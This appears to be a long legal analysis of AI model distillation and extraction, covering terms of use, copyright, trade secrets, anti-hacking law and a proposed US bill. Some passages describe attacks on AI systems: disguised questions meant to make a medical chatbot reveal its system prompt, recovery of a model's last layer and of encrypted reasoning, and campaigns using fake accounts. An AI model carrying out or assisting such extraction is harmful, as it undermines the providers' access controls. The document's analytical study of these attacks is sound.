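| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | No competing models, with an exception for some classifiers | No "model extraction or stealing attacks", unless the law overrides the ban | Only as the service permits |
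| Anthropic, individuals (October 2025) | No competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence" | No reverse engineering, unless the law overrides the ban | No scraping, and no bots or scripts without an API key |
| Anthropic, businesses (June 2025) | No "competing AI models" | No attempts to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" | Normal use of the API |
| Google, Gemini API (March 2026) | No "models that compete with the Services" | No attempts to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate" any component | Normal use of the API, with limits on answers that use Google Search |
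| Google, general (July 2026) | No "machine learning models or related AI technology" | No reverse engineering to extract proprietary information, unless the law allows it | No automated access that a page's machine-readable instructions rule out |

The date of Anthropic's commercial terms comes from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. According to the site, OpenAI's business agreement is now dated 1 January 2026.

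Google's general terms contain the broadest ban, because it applies whether or not the new model competes with anything. If those terms conflict with the terms for a particular service, the service's terms apply. Microsoft's ban is also broad. Its 2024 agreement forbids using data from its AI services to improve "any other AI service", even indirectly, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), which collects such clauses from many developers.

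Some developers of open-weight models allow distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, a short open-source licence with very few conditions, and said that people could use the model to train others. Meta at first forbade using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. It dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but now requires the name of any derivative model to begin with "Llama". (DeepSeek called its Llama-based students DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, which has the word in the wrong place.)

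Cohere's research arm banned people from using its Aya Expanse model to generate training data for commercial purposes, which seems to leave academics free to train a surrogate. None of the three large companies distinguishes commercial from noncommercial use in its ban on training.

### How the terms apply to research

Suppose a university team collects 20,000 answers through an API, trains a surrogate on them to study the original model, and never releases the surrogate. The team probably wouldn't break the bans on competing models. None of the terms in the table defines "compete", but in the ordinary sense of the word, a model that nobody else can use doesn't compete with anything.

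Some researchers have clearer permission under OpenAI's business agreement. Its ban on developing competing models has an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. A surrogate that predicts whether a model would approve a loan fits this description, but the makers of one that writes text would have to argue that it doesn't compete. The exception makes that argument slightly harder, because exempting unreleased classifiers may mean OpenAI believes an unreleased model can compete.

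The bans on extraction are a bigger problem. Anthropic's business customers may not "duplicate" the service, and Google's may not "replicate" any component of it. A surrogate imitates a model's behaviour but leaves out most of the service. Still, the higher its fidelity, the more it looks like a duplicate. OpenAI doesn't define "model extraction". The phrase surely covers recovering a model's last layer, which Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI's permission, and it might cover surrogates too. Anthropic's usage policy, which is part of its contract with customers, has also required permission before anyone trains a model on Claude's output, whether or not the model competes. A cautious team would therefore ask the provider for permission before building a surrogate.

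A researcher with an ordinary ChatGPT or Claude subscription would break the provider's terms by using a script to collect answers from the website, even without training a model on them. Paying for API access avoids this problem.

Google's rule about answers that draw on its search engine is unusually strict. Customers may not "analyze, train on, or otherwise learn from" them, and may store them only for a few listed purposes. Using the API to study how accurately Gemini summarises the news would seem to break this rule.

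Researchers also publish transcripts so that others can check their work, and a developer might then train on them. OpenAI and Anthropic assign customers whatever rights they have in the output, and Google claims no ownership of it. OpenAI's ban covers what its customers do with the output, and publishing an audit isn't developing a competing model. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid supporting a third party's attempt at banned conduct. But the banned conduct is accessing the service to build a competitor, or duplicating the service, and someone who downloads a published file hasn't accessed the service. So an auditor who publishes in good faith is probably safe. But a proxy service that sells its customers' conversations to a developer has already broken the ban on reselling access.

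### Copyright in outputs and weights

If a company owned the copyright in its model's answers, it could sue anyone who copied them, with or without a contract. Software licences usually rely on copyright in this way. The owner permits copying on certain conditions, and anyone who ignores them infringes the copyright. Henderson, of Princeton, and Lemley, of Stanford, argue that AI companies probably have no copyright on which to base such a licence.

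American copyright law requires a human author, so a model's outputs may not be protected. In 2023 guidance, the US Copyright Office gave the example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the subject and style, but the model determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. The Office compared the prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist and concluded that nobody had a copyright in such a poem. A user who rewrites or arranges the result may own that contribution, but the AI company has an even weaker claim than the user.

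Henderson and Lemley think most model weights don't qualify for copyright, for similar reasons. People choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Copyright law also excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation, and the weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs. This matters mainly for open-weight models, whose developers rely on licences, because a distiller who uses an API never copies the weights.

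Philipp (2026), in *From Prompt to Clone*, also concludes that distillation is unlikely to infringe copyright under existing US law, though she thinks lawmakers need to reconsider the rules. The expense of training a model doesn't change this. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that the US Supreme Court ruled in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that hard work alone doesn't create a copyright. The article also cites *Lotus v. Borland*, in which a court held that a spreadsheet program's menu structure was an unprotected method of operation. A model's way of solving problems seems more like a method of operation than like a novel.

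Monash Lens slightly overstates the point when it says that distillation copies behaviour and not text, because a distiller usually stores the teacher's answers word for word before training on them. Copying most of that text doesn't infringe copyright because nobody owns it, but if Claude reproduces a page of a novel, the novelist still owns that page. The conversations that proxy services resell also contain customers' prompts, and Henderson and Lemley accept that a sufficiently creative prompt may have copyright. A customer whose long, original prompts ended up in a training set might have a better copyright claim than Anthropic, unless the customer had agreed to let the service use them.

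### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

A company without a copyright can still sue for breach of contract. But state law governs contracts in the United States, and federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that are effectively copyright claims. Henderson and Lemley argue that a promise not to copy text that anyone may copy comes close to a private copyright, and that some courts will refuse to enforce it.

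Courts disagree about whether a company can use a contract to stop people from copying material it holds no copyright in. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence on a database of telephone listings, even assuming the listings had no copyright. It reasoned that a contract affects only the people who make it, whereas copyright affects everyone. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), an appeals court in New York ruled against the lyrics website Genius, which had accused Google of breaking the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the songs, and the court held that its contract claim was too much like a copyright claim.

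OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all choose California law for their American customers, so decisions there matter most. In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells public posts. He thought X was trying to control material that belonged to its users or to nobody. The ruling supports Henderson and Lemley's view, but other judges don't have to follow it, and Bright Data was collecting public web pages, while a distiller uses a paid service.

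The wording of a ban might also affect whether a court upholds it. Henderson and Lemley note that the law treats access to information differently from copying it. OpenAI's terms say customers own their output but restrict what they do with it, while Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the purpose for which customers access the service. A court could more easily see Anthropic's clause as an ordinary condition on the use of its computers, though a judge who looks at the practical effect may find little difference between the two.

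Even without preemption, a court might strike down a ban on competing models under antitrust law or as a misuse of intellectual property to restrict competition. Henderson and Lemley expect such bans to be harder to enforce than "responsible use" terms, which forbid things like disinformation and sexual images of people who haven't consented. But many of their arguments weaken both kinds of terms, which is why they describe themselves as "of two minds". For example, if Meta has no copyright in Llama's weights, it may also have trouble enforcing its licence against someone who uses Llama to harass people.

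### Enforcing the terms against a customer

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley is that a business that pays for an API has made a real agreement. Lee says in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legal stakes depend on how the developer got access to the teacher and what contractual or statutory limits applied. Courts are often sceptical of terms that a website only links to at the bottom of a page, because visitors may never have seen them. But OpenAI's business customers click "I agree" or accept an order form, and Anthropic's terms take effect when the customer consents electronically or first uses the service, whichever is earlier. An American start-up that clicked "I agree", paid for a year and trained a rival chatbot would have difficulty arguing that it hadn't accepted the terms.

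The accused Chinese developers are in a different position, because many of them reached Claude through proxy services. If SenseTime bought its transcripts from data vendors, as Anthropic reports, the proxy operators who saved the conversations had accepted Anthropic's terms, but the vendors and SenseTime may not have. Henderson and Lemley write that the terms don't "run with" the output. A contract claim would be easier against a developer that directs a proxy operator's work, because a court might treat the operator as the developer's agent, but Anthropic would have to prove the connection.

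A company can try other claims against a third party, such as misappropriating trade secrets, misusing computers, or inducing someone to break a contract. Regulators might act too. Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in February 2025 that DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. Henderson and Lemley doubt that these routes would help much, partly because preemption also limits many state-law claims.

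A company that wins a contract claim might also recover little. Suppose a business pays Anthropic $2 million for a year of API access, trains a model on the answers, and uses it to take $50 million in profits from Anthropic (invented figures). Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. If a court applied them as written, Anthropic could recover at most $2 million, and perhaps nothing, because it would need to show some loss other than lost profits and the customer has already paid for the answers.

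OpenAI protected itself better in its May 2025 agreement. The exclusion of lost profits doesn't apply to customers who break its restrictions, and the cap doesn't apply to wilful misconduct. OpenAI could therefore ask for the whole $50 million, but it would have to prove that it lost those sales because of distillation rather than the rival's own work. That would be difficult because experts disagree about how much distillation contributes to a finished model.

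Both companies can also ask for an injunction, a court order to stop. This could be a serious threat to an American company, but it would do much less against a developer in China that has already published its weights.

The consumer terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic cap what the company might owe the customer, but not what the customer might owe the company. On paper, a student with a Claude subscription has less protection from a large claim than a business customer does.

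### Lawsuits and account bans

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms. Meta had come closest in 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to websites hosting leaked copies of its LLaMA model. It gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices. OpenEvidence, which makes a medical AI system, has since sued rivals over queries to its model. In their published accounts of the 2026 campaigns, Anthropic and OpenAI don't report suing anyone.

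Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers hold back from suing because their legal case is uncertain. This is plausible, since the companies can afford lawyers and have had plenty of chances. But there are other good explanations. The largest alleged copyists are in China, where an American judgment would be hard to enforce. A lawsuit could force a company to reveal how it detects distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic also send most disputes to private arbitration, so a claim for damages might never become public.

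A company can close an account without going to court. Anthropic can suspend a business customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the rules, and OpenAI has similar powers. A researcher who works under a real name might lose access halfway through a study, and couldn't switch to new accounts, as Alibaba did, without breaking more rules.

Even a term that would fail in court can deter researchers, since some, such as graduate students, can't afford to challenge it. In late 2023, when researchers were testing whether image generators reproduced copyrighted pictures, Midjourney warned in its terms that it would "come find You and collect that money from You" if a user knowingly infringed. The company removed the threat after researchers complained about its chilling effect.

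### The companies' own training data

AI companies trained their models on huge amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking, and now object when others train on their models' answers. Henderson and Lemley, among others, point out this inconsistency. They also cite Meta, which refused to let Apple collect material from Facebook for AI training.

OpenAI defends its own training on publicly available material as fair use, an exception to copyright. The companies object to distillation on different grounds, saying that customers promised not to do it and that some used false identities to get access. American courts have also considered how a company obtained its data. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

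This answer works well for fake accounts and stolen payment cards, because the objection to fraud doesn't depend on copyright law. It works less well for the training itself. Many websites whose text ended up in training sets had terms against scraping, just as Claude has terms against distillation. An AI company can reply that its customers clicked to accept its terms, while most visitors to a website did not. But if it also argues that copyright law overrides the website's terms, distillers can use the same argument against the company's terms.

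Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid than leave the choice to companies' terms. A statute, unlike a contract, could bind a developer that bought its transcripts from a vendor. It could also exempt a university that trained a surrogate model for an audit, which the three companies have so far chosen not to do in their terms.

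## The OpenEvidence lawsuits and the law of reverse engineering

A company with weak copyright and contract claims can still accuse a rival of stealing trade secrets or hacking its computers. OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions, made both claims in 2025 against competitors it accused of extracting information through the chatbot. The cases ended without a ruling on whether a model's hidden instructions are a trade secret. American law allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a lawfully obtained product works by examining or testing it. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers a model that customers can use but don't possess.

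### Three lawsuits

OpenEvidence gives American health professionals unlimited free use of its chatbot if they register with a National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number that the government issues to each provider. When the company filed its first lawsuit, everyone else could ask only two questions a week and used a model trained on less data.

OpenEvidence filed that lawsuit in February 2025 against Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, over the system prompt of OpenEvidence's chatbot, its hidden standing instructions. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleged that Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, had registered with the number of a medical professional in Florida and, in November 2024, had sent the chatbot dozens of messages that looked like medical questions but were designed to make it reveal its system prompt.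 OpenEvidence sued for trade secret theft, computer fraud, breach of contract, unfair competition and bypassing technical locks on a copyrighted work. It alleged only "on information and belief", without claiming to know, that Pathway had obtained and used some of the system prompt.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that the lawsuit rested on a single 15-minute chat, in which the chatbot kept answering that the questions were outside its scope. Mullie had given his real name and email address and, as a Canadian doctor, had no American provider number. Pathway also argued that AI companies often open accounts to test their competitors, and said that OpenEvidence's technical lead had falsely registered with Pathway as a physician.

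Pathway's brief mainly argued that OpenEvidence hadn't identified a trade secret and that Pathway hadn't taken one. It didn't argue lawful reverse engineering, which is how Perko describes Pathway's defence in *Defending the Algorithm*.

In June 2025 OpenEvidence filed similar lawsuits against Veracity Health and Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors. Doximity then bought Pathway. In October OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again, and said it would pursue the allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). A week later OpenEvidence told a court that it had settled with Veracity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

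Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025) described the Doximity case as a trade secrets lawsuit. But in its amended complaint of October 2025, OpenEvidence claimed only computer fraud, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass, according to Doximity's quarterly report (2026). OpenEvidence may have thought its trade secret claim was weak, or it may not have wanted to describe its system prompt to a competitor in court.

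In January 2026 the judge dismissed the trespass claim and let the other three proceed, along with Doximity's counterclaims for false advertising and defamation. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling meant only that OpenEvidence might win if it proved them. The case paused for mediation in June. *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the companies have now settled.

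### What counts as a secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue anyone who misappropriates it. Under 18 U.S.C. 1839(3), information qualifies as a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because competitors don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

OpenEvidence's lead lawyer, Stephen Broome, said that the law clearly protects underlying computer code, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. A system prompt, however, is usually written in ordinary language, so it is more like a staff manual than a program. A manual can also be a trade secret, but its owner has to explain what in it is secret and valuable. Pathway Medical complained that OpenEvidence had called its system prompt a "brain" and a "crown jewel" without showing it to the court,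 even in confidence. Pathway also pointed out that Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, doubted that the information was worth much. He told Bloomberg Law, in *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), that a system prompt is "a really thin layer of instructions" on top of an existing model. He also said that getting a model to reveal one is "a competitive sport".

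OpenEvidence had a better argument about reasonable measures. It said that only a handful of employees could see the system prompt, that it encrypted its code and trained the model not to reveal the prompt, and that its terms banned attempts to extract it. Courts don't expect perfect security. They let software companies claim secrecy for source code even after selling the program to the public, because customers receive a version that is hard to turn back into source code. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that a chatbot is different because it may reveal its instructions to someone who asks in the right way. The guide, written by lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges, suggests that courts may come to expect AI companies to test their models against such questions and keep logs of suspicious conversations.

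Even if the information is secret, the owner must show that someone acquired, disclosed or used it. Pathway argued that a failed attempt isn't enough. That is mostly right for damages claims, but a court can also forbid a "threatened" misappropriation. This is probably why OpenEvidence accused Pathway of having "acquired or threatened to acquire" its secrets. The federal criminal law on trade secret theft does punish attempts.

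### The freedom to reverse engineer

Acquiring a secret is unlawful only if the person used improper means, or knew or had reason to know that someone else had. Section 1839(6) lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and espionage as improper means. Paragraph (B) excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation, and other lawful means of acquisition.

The courts had established this freedom long before Congress wrote it into the Act. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), a manufacturer had developed a way to grow very large crystals for radiation detectors, and former employees had taken its secrets to a competitor. The Supreme Court ruled that state trade secret law didn't conflict with federal patent law, which gives inventors a temporary monopoly in return for publishing their inventions. One reason was that trade secret law gives much weaker protection.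 A competitor may still invent the same thing independently or work backwards from the finished product.

In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that banned people from using a finished boat hull to make a mould for copies. Bonito had sold its hull for years without a patent. The Court held that a state couldn't give such a product patent-like protection, because federal law leaves the public free to copy it. A state ban on all distillation might face the same objection. Congress has more freedom to grant such protection, and in 1998 it created a special right in boat hull designs.

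OpenEvidence compared testing a competitor's chatbot to a soft-drink maker tasting a rival's drink, and compared extracting the system prompt to sneaking into the rival's premises to get the recipe. But the law also allows the drink maker to analyse the drink in a laboratory to work out the recipe. Chambers gives the example of a YouTuber who spent a year doing this with borrowed equipment and produced a "chemically identical" Coca-Cola.

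The buyer of a boat or a soft drink can take it apart, whereas a customer of an AI company only exchanges messages with its computers. This weakens the comparison with *Bonito Boats*, but it doesn't make every question a customer asks the model improper. The customer is still studying something the company sells to the public, and sees only what the company's computers send back.

### Compulife and the use of bots

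Courts have sometimes found that people used improper means to obtain information that was in plain view. In *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers took pictures from a plane of a chemical plant that duPont was building, before the roof was on. The flight was lawful, but an appeals court held that aerial photography could still be an improper way to learn duPont's manufacturing process, because covering the whole site during construction would have been unreasonably expensive.

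*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) applied similar reasoning to automated queries. Compulife had a database of life insurance prices and let the public get quotes from it online. Its competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. The appeals court held that this could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (Tishler, 2026) quotes the court's explanation that Compulife had implicitly allowed people to take as many quotes as was humanly possible, but a bot could take far more. The trial judge later found the competitors liable for misappropriation, and the appeals court upheld that finding in 2024.

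This is an awkward precedent for auditors, because nearly all of the studies described so far used programs to send queries. But the decision doesn't make every use of a bot improper. The defendants in *Compulife* used one to take a large part of a valuable database and compete with its owner. An auditor who sends a lender's model 5,000 loan applications to measure discrimination takes much less and doesn't compete with the lender.

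### Whether distillation takes a secret

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), an article on the website of the research institute LawAI, concludes that distillation as the companies describe it is "very unlikely to support a successful trade secret claim". Its main argument is that a distiller gets the same kind of answers as any other customer, and a company can't claim that something is secret while giving it to everyone with an account.

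Tishler describes an opposing theory, on which the secret is everything that a model has learned in training. The company spent billions of dollars on it, never released it, and gives people only controlled access to its results. Tishler, who practises trade secret law, thinks a court could easily apply *Compulife* to distillation on this basis. The two views differ on each part of the legal test:

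| Legal test | Argument against a claim | Argument for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information secret? | Anyone with an account can get the answers | Outsiders can't get the weights or what the model learned as a whole |
| Did the owner take reasonable measures? | The company sells answers to the public | It keeps the weights on its servers and bans suspicious accounts |
| Does the value come from secrecy? | The company earns money by providing answers | A competitor could save much of the cost of developing a model |
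| Were the means improper? | Studying a product's behaviour is reverse engineering | Distillers used bots, false identities and thousands of accounts |

For ordinary answers, Sokhansanj's view seems more convincing. Compulife's quotes came from the database it wanted to protect, so anyone who collected enough of them had a copy of part of it. A student model trained on Claude's answers has different weights, and no number of answers reveals Claude's weights. The argument that the company chose not to release what the model learned would also forbid reverse engineering that the law allows. Coca-Cola sells its drink and withholds the recipe, but people may legally work out the recipe from the drink.

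The theory fits simple models better, because their answers can reveal the actual weights. But three well-chosen queries are enough to recover the weights of the two-feature credit model described at the start, and a competitor could argue that they were "readily ascertainable" and so never a trade secret. The last layer of OpenAI's older models falls in between, because recovering it cost only a few dollars but researchers first had to discover a method that OpenAI hadn't anticipated. Someone who used that method through an ordinary account would have a good reverse-engineering defence.

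Reasoning traces may give companies a much better claim. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could get full nonpublic reasoning, but there was no evidence of this. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that distillers recovered encrypted reasoning. Encryption is an obvious measure to keep the traces secret, and the gains in the s1 experiment are some evidence that the traces are valuable to competitors. A distiller could reply that it only asked the model questions, but that reply is less persuasive if the distiller used fraudulent accounts and knew the company was trying to hide the answers.

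A company would still have to prove that a competitor trained on what it collected. Tishler imagines a defendant that says it used another company's model only to check its own model's answers. Elon Musk described such checking as standard practice when he testified about xAI and OpenAI. The queries can look the same whether they are used for training or checking, so the company might need the defendant's internal records. The tests for identifying a student model's teacher could help, but they make too many errors to settle a case by themselves.

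Proof is even harder when someone else took the information. Developers who buy transcripts from data vendors are liable under trade secret law only if they knew, or had reason to know, how the vendors got them. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take xAI's secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). That case didn't involve querying a model, but Anthropic could have similar trouble proving a claim over the transcripts SenseTime allegedly bought.

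Tishler asks whether a start-up could also be liable if it unknowingly builds on an open-weight model distilled from someone else's. This seems unlikely if the start-up had no warning, but claiming ignorance might be harder once a company has published a detailed accusation against the model's developer.

### Broken promises and false identities

Hrdy, a Rutgers law professor who has written several papers on trade secrets in AI, expected OpenEvidence's trade secret claim in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* to look very strong at first, because Pathway had allegedly broken the terms of use and impersonated a health professional. But Hrdy doubted that a breach of the terms alone would be enough.

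Section 1839(6) mentions breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, not breach of contract in general. A customer who agrees not to reverse engineer a chatbot hasn't necessarily promised to keep anything confidential, and Hrdy thinks courts are unlikely to find such a duty in mass-market terms that nobody negotiates. Some courts have nevertheless held that knowingly breaking a website's terms is an improper way to get information. Tishler considers the question open for distillation. Courts have good reason to require more than a contractual ban on reverse engineering, because otherwise companies could remove the freedom in paragraph (B) by adding a sentence to their terms.

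A false identity does provide something more, because the statute lists misrepresentation. But it should matter whether the lie gave the person access to the secret. Pathway Medical argued that Mullie could have asked the same questions without an account. At the limit of two questions a week without one, even 24 questions would have taken 12 weeks, so the account he allegedly got with someone else's number made the attempt much easier. By contrast, a researcher who gives a false name to get the same access as everyone else misleads the company but gains little from the lie.

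A stolen API key is the clearest case, because the permission to use the model was given to the customer who owns the key, not to the thief. The thief can be liable under computer crime law even without learning anything that counts as a trade secret.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to get information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding the access one has. Victims can also sue. Unlike a trade secret claim, a CFAA claim doesn't require the information to be secret.

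In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. Department rules forbade this, but his login gave him access to the record. The Supreme Court ruled that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because the CFAA is about which parts of a computer someone may enter, not their reasons for entering. The Court described the test as whether the gates are up or down, but left open whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether a written policy can too. A customer who pays for Claude under their real name and uses it to train a competing model has broken Anthropic's terms but probably hasn't broken the CFAA.

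The legal risk is higher when someone gets around a barrier. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered others' credentials on a public state website to get protected records. Creating new accounts after a ban could also violate the CFAA. Sokhansanj thinks the CFAA is a more promising basis than trade secret law for legal action against mass distillation, because it targets the fraudulent access without turning a model's answers into property.

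Pathway relied on *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which an appeals court in California found that the CFAA probably doesn't cover collecting data from public websites. It also quoted *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) for the rule that breaking a website's terms isn't enough to violate the CFAA. But Facebook won its CFAA claim in that case because Power kept accessing its site after receiving a letter telling it to stop. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had done this too.

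A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 in a year. OpenEvidence said it had spent more than this investigating and blocking Pathway's accounts. Pathway replied that the law covers only technological harm, such as damaged files. *Van Buren* gives this argument some support, but the Act's definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence. The judge in the Doximity case let OpenEvidence's CFAA claim proceed, which suggests that a company can plausibly claim hacking when someone uses false credentials to question its chatbot.

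Honest researchers could also face legal risk. An auditor might use several accounts to check whether a company is secretly altering its answers, or open a new account after an automated system mistakenly bans the first. The auditor's motives may persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges, but under *Van Buren* liability depends mainly on whether the auditor was authorized to access the system.

### Whether EU law reaches a remote service

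The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive defines a trade secret much as American law does. Article 3 allows people to learn a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is available to the public. They may do the same with a product in their lawful possession if they have no valid legal duty not to acquire the secret. Recital 16, in the directive's explanatory introduction, adds that a contract can rule out reverse engineering, although the law may limit such contracts.

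This wording leaves it unclear whether a contract can stop people from studying a product on public sale. Germany's version of the law applies the duty only to products in someone's possession, which favours researchers who study public ones. It is also unclear whether a chatbot on a company's servers is a "product or object". "Testing" is quite a good description of what an auditor does to a chatbot, but lawmakers seem to have been thinking mainly of things people can hold or take apart.

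Auditors may also have a defence under Article 5 of the directive, which covers people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the public interest. It could help someone who found that a lender's model illegally discriminated, but not a competitor that wanted to copy the model.

The Software Directive of 2009 gives stronger rights to people who have a copy of a program. Article 5(3) lets them observe, study and test how the program works to find the ideas behind it, as long as they do so while running it in ways they are entitled to. Article 8 voids any contract term that takes this right away. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), World Programming had bought a licence for SAS's statistical software and studied how it behaved to write a competing program. The EU's Court of Justice held that SAS couldn't use copyright in its program to prevent this, even though the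 licence restricted how World Programming could use the software.

An API customer probably can't rely on Article 5(3), because it applies to someone with "a right to use a copy" and the only copy is on the company's servers. A person who downloads an open-weight model has a better argument, though lawyers could still dispute whether a file of weights is a computer program.

A lack of copyright may strengthen a company's contract in the EU. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice considered a database that EU database law might not protect. It held that, if so, the law's user rights would not apply either, and Ryanair could restrict use of the database by contract, subject to national law. If courts applied the same reasoning to a model's answers, a ban on distillation might be easier to enforce in the EU than in the United States, where copyright law may override it.

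### China's unfair-competition rules

China also permits reverse engineering. Under a 2020 interpretation by its Supreme People's Court, a company doesn't infringe a trade secret if it obtains a product through public channels and works out the technology by taking the product apart, measuring it or analysing it. A company that first obtained the secret improperly can't use reverse engineering as a defence.

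Chinese courts have also protected AI models under the general ban on unfair competition, without requiring the owner to prove a trade secret. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, over a model that turned people's pictures into comic-style drawings. A competing camera app had used a model with nearly the same structure and parameters. The court held that Douyin's investment in the model gave it a commercial interest that competitors couldn't simply take. The case concerned copying the model itself, so it doesn't establish that training a student model on another model's answers is unfair. The matching parameters were central evidence against the camera app, and a student model normally has different parameters from the original.

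China's revised unfair-competition law, which took effect in October 2025, fits the distillation disputes more closely. It forbids companies to use fraud or evade technical controls to obtain data that another company lawfully holds, if this harms that company and disrupts competition. If Anthropic's account of fake identities and evaded bans is correct, the Chinese developers may have broken this law. Anthropic would have to persuade a court that Claude's answers are data it holds and that the developers harmed its business. Showing harm within China would be especially hard, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there.

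## The US memorandum and bill against model extraction

US trade secret and anti-hacking laws don't mention distillation. In April 2026 the White House issued a memorandum about Chinese distillation campaigns, in which it mainly promised to help American companies. That month a House committee approved a much stronger bill, which would let the government publicly name and punish foreign organisations that run distillation campaigns. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

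### The White House memorandum

On 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released National Security and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4), signed by the office's director, Michael Kratsios. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memorandum's main finding, that foreign entities based mostly in China are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems".

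In the memorandum, the administration commits to telling American AI companies who is trying to distil their models and how, helping the companies coordinate, and working with them to develop best practices for detecting and stopping campaigns. It also promises to "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable, which commits it to very little.

The administration began with diplomacy and public accusations. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. Johnson (2026) reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that a senior White House official accused Moonshot in July of covertly distilling Claude Fable.

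### The bill's progress

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's page on the bill.

In June Huizenga tried to add the bill to the annual defence authorisation act by filing an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) with the House Rules Committee. This version kept the original definitions but put the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department. It isn't among the more than 300 floor amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* list, so the House seems to have left it out of the defence act. MeriTalk reported that the House passed the act by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July.

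The House and Senate could still add the model theft bill to the final text of the 2027 defense authorization act. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's act with a Senate committee's version. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the model theft bill.

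### What counts as an attack

The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed-source model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also do at least one of these things:

- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms that specifically ban using the model's outputs to build or improve another model

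Training that follows the terms, or that the owner has expressly allowed, is not an attack. The bill calls such authorised training "a legitimate research method", but has no exception for unauthorised research.

The definition covers any AI model, not only the most advanced, whose American owner keeps the weights private and controls access through an API and terms of service, so a lender's credit model could qualify. It sets no minimum number of queries. A French researcher who broke a lender's ban on copying could commit an attack with three queries to the two-feature credit model described at the start, though officials would be unlikely to pursue the case.

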